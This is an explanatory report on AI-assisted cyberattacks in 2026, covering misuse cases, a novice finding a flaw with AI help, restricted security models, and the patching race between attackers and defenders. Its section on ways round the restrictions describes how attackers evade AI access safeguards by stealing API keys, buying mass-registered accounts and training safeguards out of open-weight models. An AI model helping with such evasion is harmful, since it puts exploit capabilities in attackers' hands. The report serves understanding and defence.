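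*Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider in which attackers used an AI-based tool, reached subscriber records and planted remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers have also used the framework that turns patches into exploits.

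| Case | Confirmed harm | Unconfirmed or prevented | New flaw reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A few of about 30 targets breached | Attempts on the rest | No |
| Two-factor bypass | None known | Planned mass attack | Yes |
| Medical-imaging software | One university server taken over | Second university network | Yes |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Large data thefts | Claimed remote control of home car chargers | Not stated |
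| Internet provider | Subscriber records reached, three servers compromised | None reported | Not stated |

The confirmed thefts are far larger in the cases where nobody has reported a new flaw. New exploits may still be important, because victims often never learn how an intruder got in, and a careful attacker with a valuable zero-day would try hard to avoid detection, so this table may miss such cases.

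### What an untrained person can do

Greg Otto is a reporter who covers computer security but describes himself as better with words than code. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026), he recounts finding a vulnerability in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw was in WPIDE, an add-on for the website software WordPress that more than 40,000 sites use. An outside security company confirmed it within a day, and it received an entry in the CVE list.

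The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into making a change the user didn't intend. Exploiting it therefore requires tricking an administrator, and Otto doubts that it will become another PHP2Shell. But the model supplied most of what a beginner lacks, suggesting what sort of software to examine, explaining unfamiliar terms and telling him what to search for. At first he followed its instructions without understanding them.

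One success doesn't show how often beginners succeed, and a reporter who found nothing in six hours might not have written about it. Otto also chose his target sensibly, with the model's help, avoiding abandoned software and anything as heavily examined as Linux. His conclusion that the barrier to discovery has disappeared for many types of flaw is fair if it applies to software of moderate quality that has received moderate scrutiny.

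The Anthropic engineers without security training went much further, getting a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. But unlike Otto, they had one of the strongest models, a scaffold built by specialists, and the ability to judge whether a program was running properly. This suggests that a better model and scaffold can replace a good deal of security knowledge, though a software engineer at an AI company is still far from an average person.

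Finding a flaw or writing an exploit is also only part of committing a crime. The thieves in Anthropic's cases had to choose victims, hide their identities, recognise valuable data and extort money. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that dangerous users now differ from the rest more in orchestration (arranging agents and tools to carry out a whole operation) than in technical skill. Orchestration is probably an easier skill to learn than exploit writing, and anyone can download a framework that does much of it.

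### What skilled people gain

Experts can already do this work, so the benefit to them is saved time. In October 2026 the security firm XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to combine three flaws into an attack chain that went from the Chrome browser to running code on Windows. The work took six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026), whose headline gives the chain's value as $250,000. Google has fixed all three flaws.

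A few years ago, only a small group of specialists could have built such a chain, and XBOW's researchers are specialists. The case shows that experts could attack a hard target quickly without one of the restricted models, but it doesn't show that Otto could have done the same with the model they used.

The gain may be largest for people who understand computers but could never have afforded a team of specialists. Anthropic describes individual criminals and a lone political activist sustaining campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have required many skilled operators. CyberScoop highlights another of Anthropic's cases, in which Chinese undergraduates ran an operation to produce exploits. As a result, investigators can no longer tell from an attack's apparent sophistication whether it came from a government or a small group.

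### Restricting the strongest models

AI companies have responded by limiting who can use their models for security work. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and set up a programme for defenders, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic provided free use of the model. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

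Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, including some less committed to using them safely, so it wanted to give the owners of important software a head start in finding and repairing flaws. This helps the organisations that get the head start and everyone who uses their software. It does much less for a small project like MONAI Label, which may not be on anyone's list of critical software.

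Access has since become wider and more formal. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. Approved users get models that block fewer security requests, including Mythos 5.1. The programme assesses the person because a request to find a flaw in a program and show that it is exploitable looks the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or from a thief. A model that refused all such requests could not help defenders with this work.

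OpenAI has taken a slightly different approach, reserving GPT-6 Cyber for approved customers but releasing a powerful general model more widely. Constantin reports that OpenAI gave that model, GPT-6.2 Astra, a "Critical" security rating and still launched it in November. Safeguards are the main thing keeping ordinary users from the strongest abilities of a model like this.

Some evidence suggests that restrictions work. In all the cyber cases it found up to August 2026, Anthropic saw attackers use its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not Mythos or Fable, its most capable ones. The company credits the safeguards on those two models. But attackers may also have avoided them because weaker models were good enough, and a company can count only the misuse it detects.

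### Ways round the restrictions

Checking customers' identities does not help when attackers steal an approved customer's access. During several break-ins, the ShinyHunters affiliates took API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to an AI company. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes a trade in anonymous access to premium models, supported by services that automatically register large numbers of accounts.

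Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, the internal settings that training produces. The developer can't monitor this use, ban users, recall downloaded copies, or stop people from training the safeguards away.

The best open-weight models trail the leaders by four to six months, according to AISI figures in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, therefore expects abilities comparable to those of the Astra models to reach open models during 2027. If models' security abilities also keep doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the ability of the best open model relative to the leader is between

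2^(−6/4.7) ≈ 41% and 2^(−4/4.7) ≈ 55%

A model with half the measured ability isn't necessarily half as dangerous, because the danger also depends on the target. GPT-5.6 Sol is only a few months older than the Astra models, but it never got through the Zero Energy network, which they got through in every completed run. A model four months behind can fail every time against a hard target, though the gap may make no difference against a server with an old, published flaw.

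Restrictions can also fail because someone else builds an equivalent model. The defence research institute RUSI notes that OpenAI introduced a security model soon after Mythos Preview, and that China's 360 Digital Security Group has reported significant progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities. RUSI concludes that such capabilities will probably spread and that controlling a single model won't contain them. Access limits can still delay the spread, which helps a good deal if defenders use the time.

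### Which side benefits, and when

The usual argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one way in, while defenders have to close them all. The usual counterargument is that defenders can search their own software first, with the source code and help from its developers, and that a repair removes the flaw for every attacker at once. Which side has the advantage depends on how many flaws defenders fix before an attacker finds them.

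Suppose a program contains n serious flaws. An attacker finds each with probability a, and defenders have already fixed each with probability d. If all of this is independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one unfixed flaw is

1 − [1 − a(1 − d)]ⁿ

If there are 50 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one, the chance that the attacker finds at least one unfixed flaw is 99.5% when defenders have fixed none. It is still about 40% when they have fixed 90% of the flaws, and it falls to 5% only when they have fixed 99%. Defenders therefore gain little protection from the first fixes and most of it from the last ones.

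The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is probably too pessimistic. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so defenders who search first will remove the ones the attacker would have found. Calif and Wiz separately found the same critical flaw in PHP, which is evidence of this overlap. But OpenAI's model found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox after Anthropic's models had helped its developers fix hundreds, so a search with one company's model can leave many for another's to find.

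The balance between attackers and defenders also changes with time. Existing software contains many old flaws, and AI has made them much easier to find, so at first the advantage goes to whoever acts on them fastest. Later, developers could use the same models to check new code before releasing it, which would leave attackers fewer flaws to find. AISI and the NCSC argue in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* that AI can help defenders strengthen systems, detect and investigate intrusions, and respond to them automatically. They also argue that organisations that prepare now can keep an advantage as models improve.

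RUSI adds that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to what people still do better than AI, such as applying niche skills, running operations that affect physical equipment, and abusing insider access. On this view, the contest would continue, with attackers putting more effort into other ways of getting in.

The hopeful case depends on developers fixing flaws as fast as they are found, and so far they haven't. Anthropic knew of 629 patches by 2 November, seven months after it launched Glasswing. If all of them arrived in that time, developers fixed about 90 of its reported flaws a month. At that rate the other 4,458 would take about four years, while the lead over open-weight models is four to six months. The real rate may be higher, since Anthropic won't hear of every patch immediately. Developers also presumably fix the worst flaws first.

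OpenAI's system produced exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws in a single run, but people still have to review the fixes. If a maintainer spent four hours understanding each flaw and reviewing its patch, the work would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years full-time. Four hours is only a guess, but curl's developers needed several hours to assess a report of five supposed vulnerabilities. Maintainers have less to do when finders carefully check the flaws themselves and draft patches, but reports from beginners may add to the work. Otto got the idea for his experiment from an OpenAI executive's talk about low-quality AI reports overwhelming open-source maintainers, and his own report was useful only because he had tested the flaw before sending it.

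### What governments expect

Official assessments describe AI mainly as a way for existing attackers to do more. On 22 June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced models would probably increase cyber risk over the coming months, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). In the AI chapter of its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's NCSC considers AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. That agrees with Anthropic's misuse cases, in which attackers used AI for the familiar aims of spying and stealing data for ransom.

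The NCSC is most worried about old technology. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, predicted that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in outdated systems on a large scale by 2028. By November the agency was warning of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. Both predictions could come true without a model discovering new flaws, because attackers could use published ones in machines that nobody has updated.

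The agency's 1 December assessment, published with the Zero Energy results, is more cautious than many of the headlines about them. As quoted by KBY Technologies, the agency says the test isn't "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the agency considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. It thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, which helps only if somebody is watching and can respond in time. It also says any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

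The NCSC advises organisations to disconnect whatever doesn't need to be on the internet, replace systems that can no longer receive patches, and patch the rest within hours instead of days. It had already warned them in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) to expect a wave of patches to deal with decades of neglected problems.
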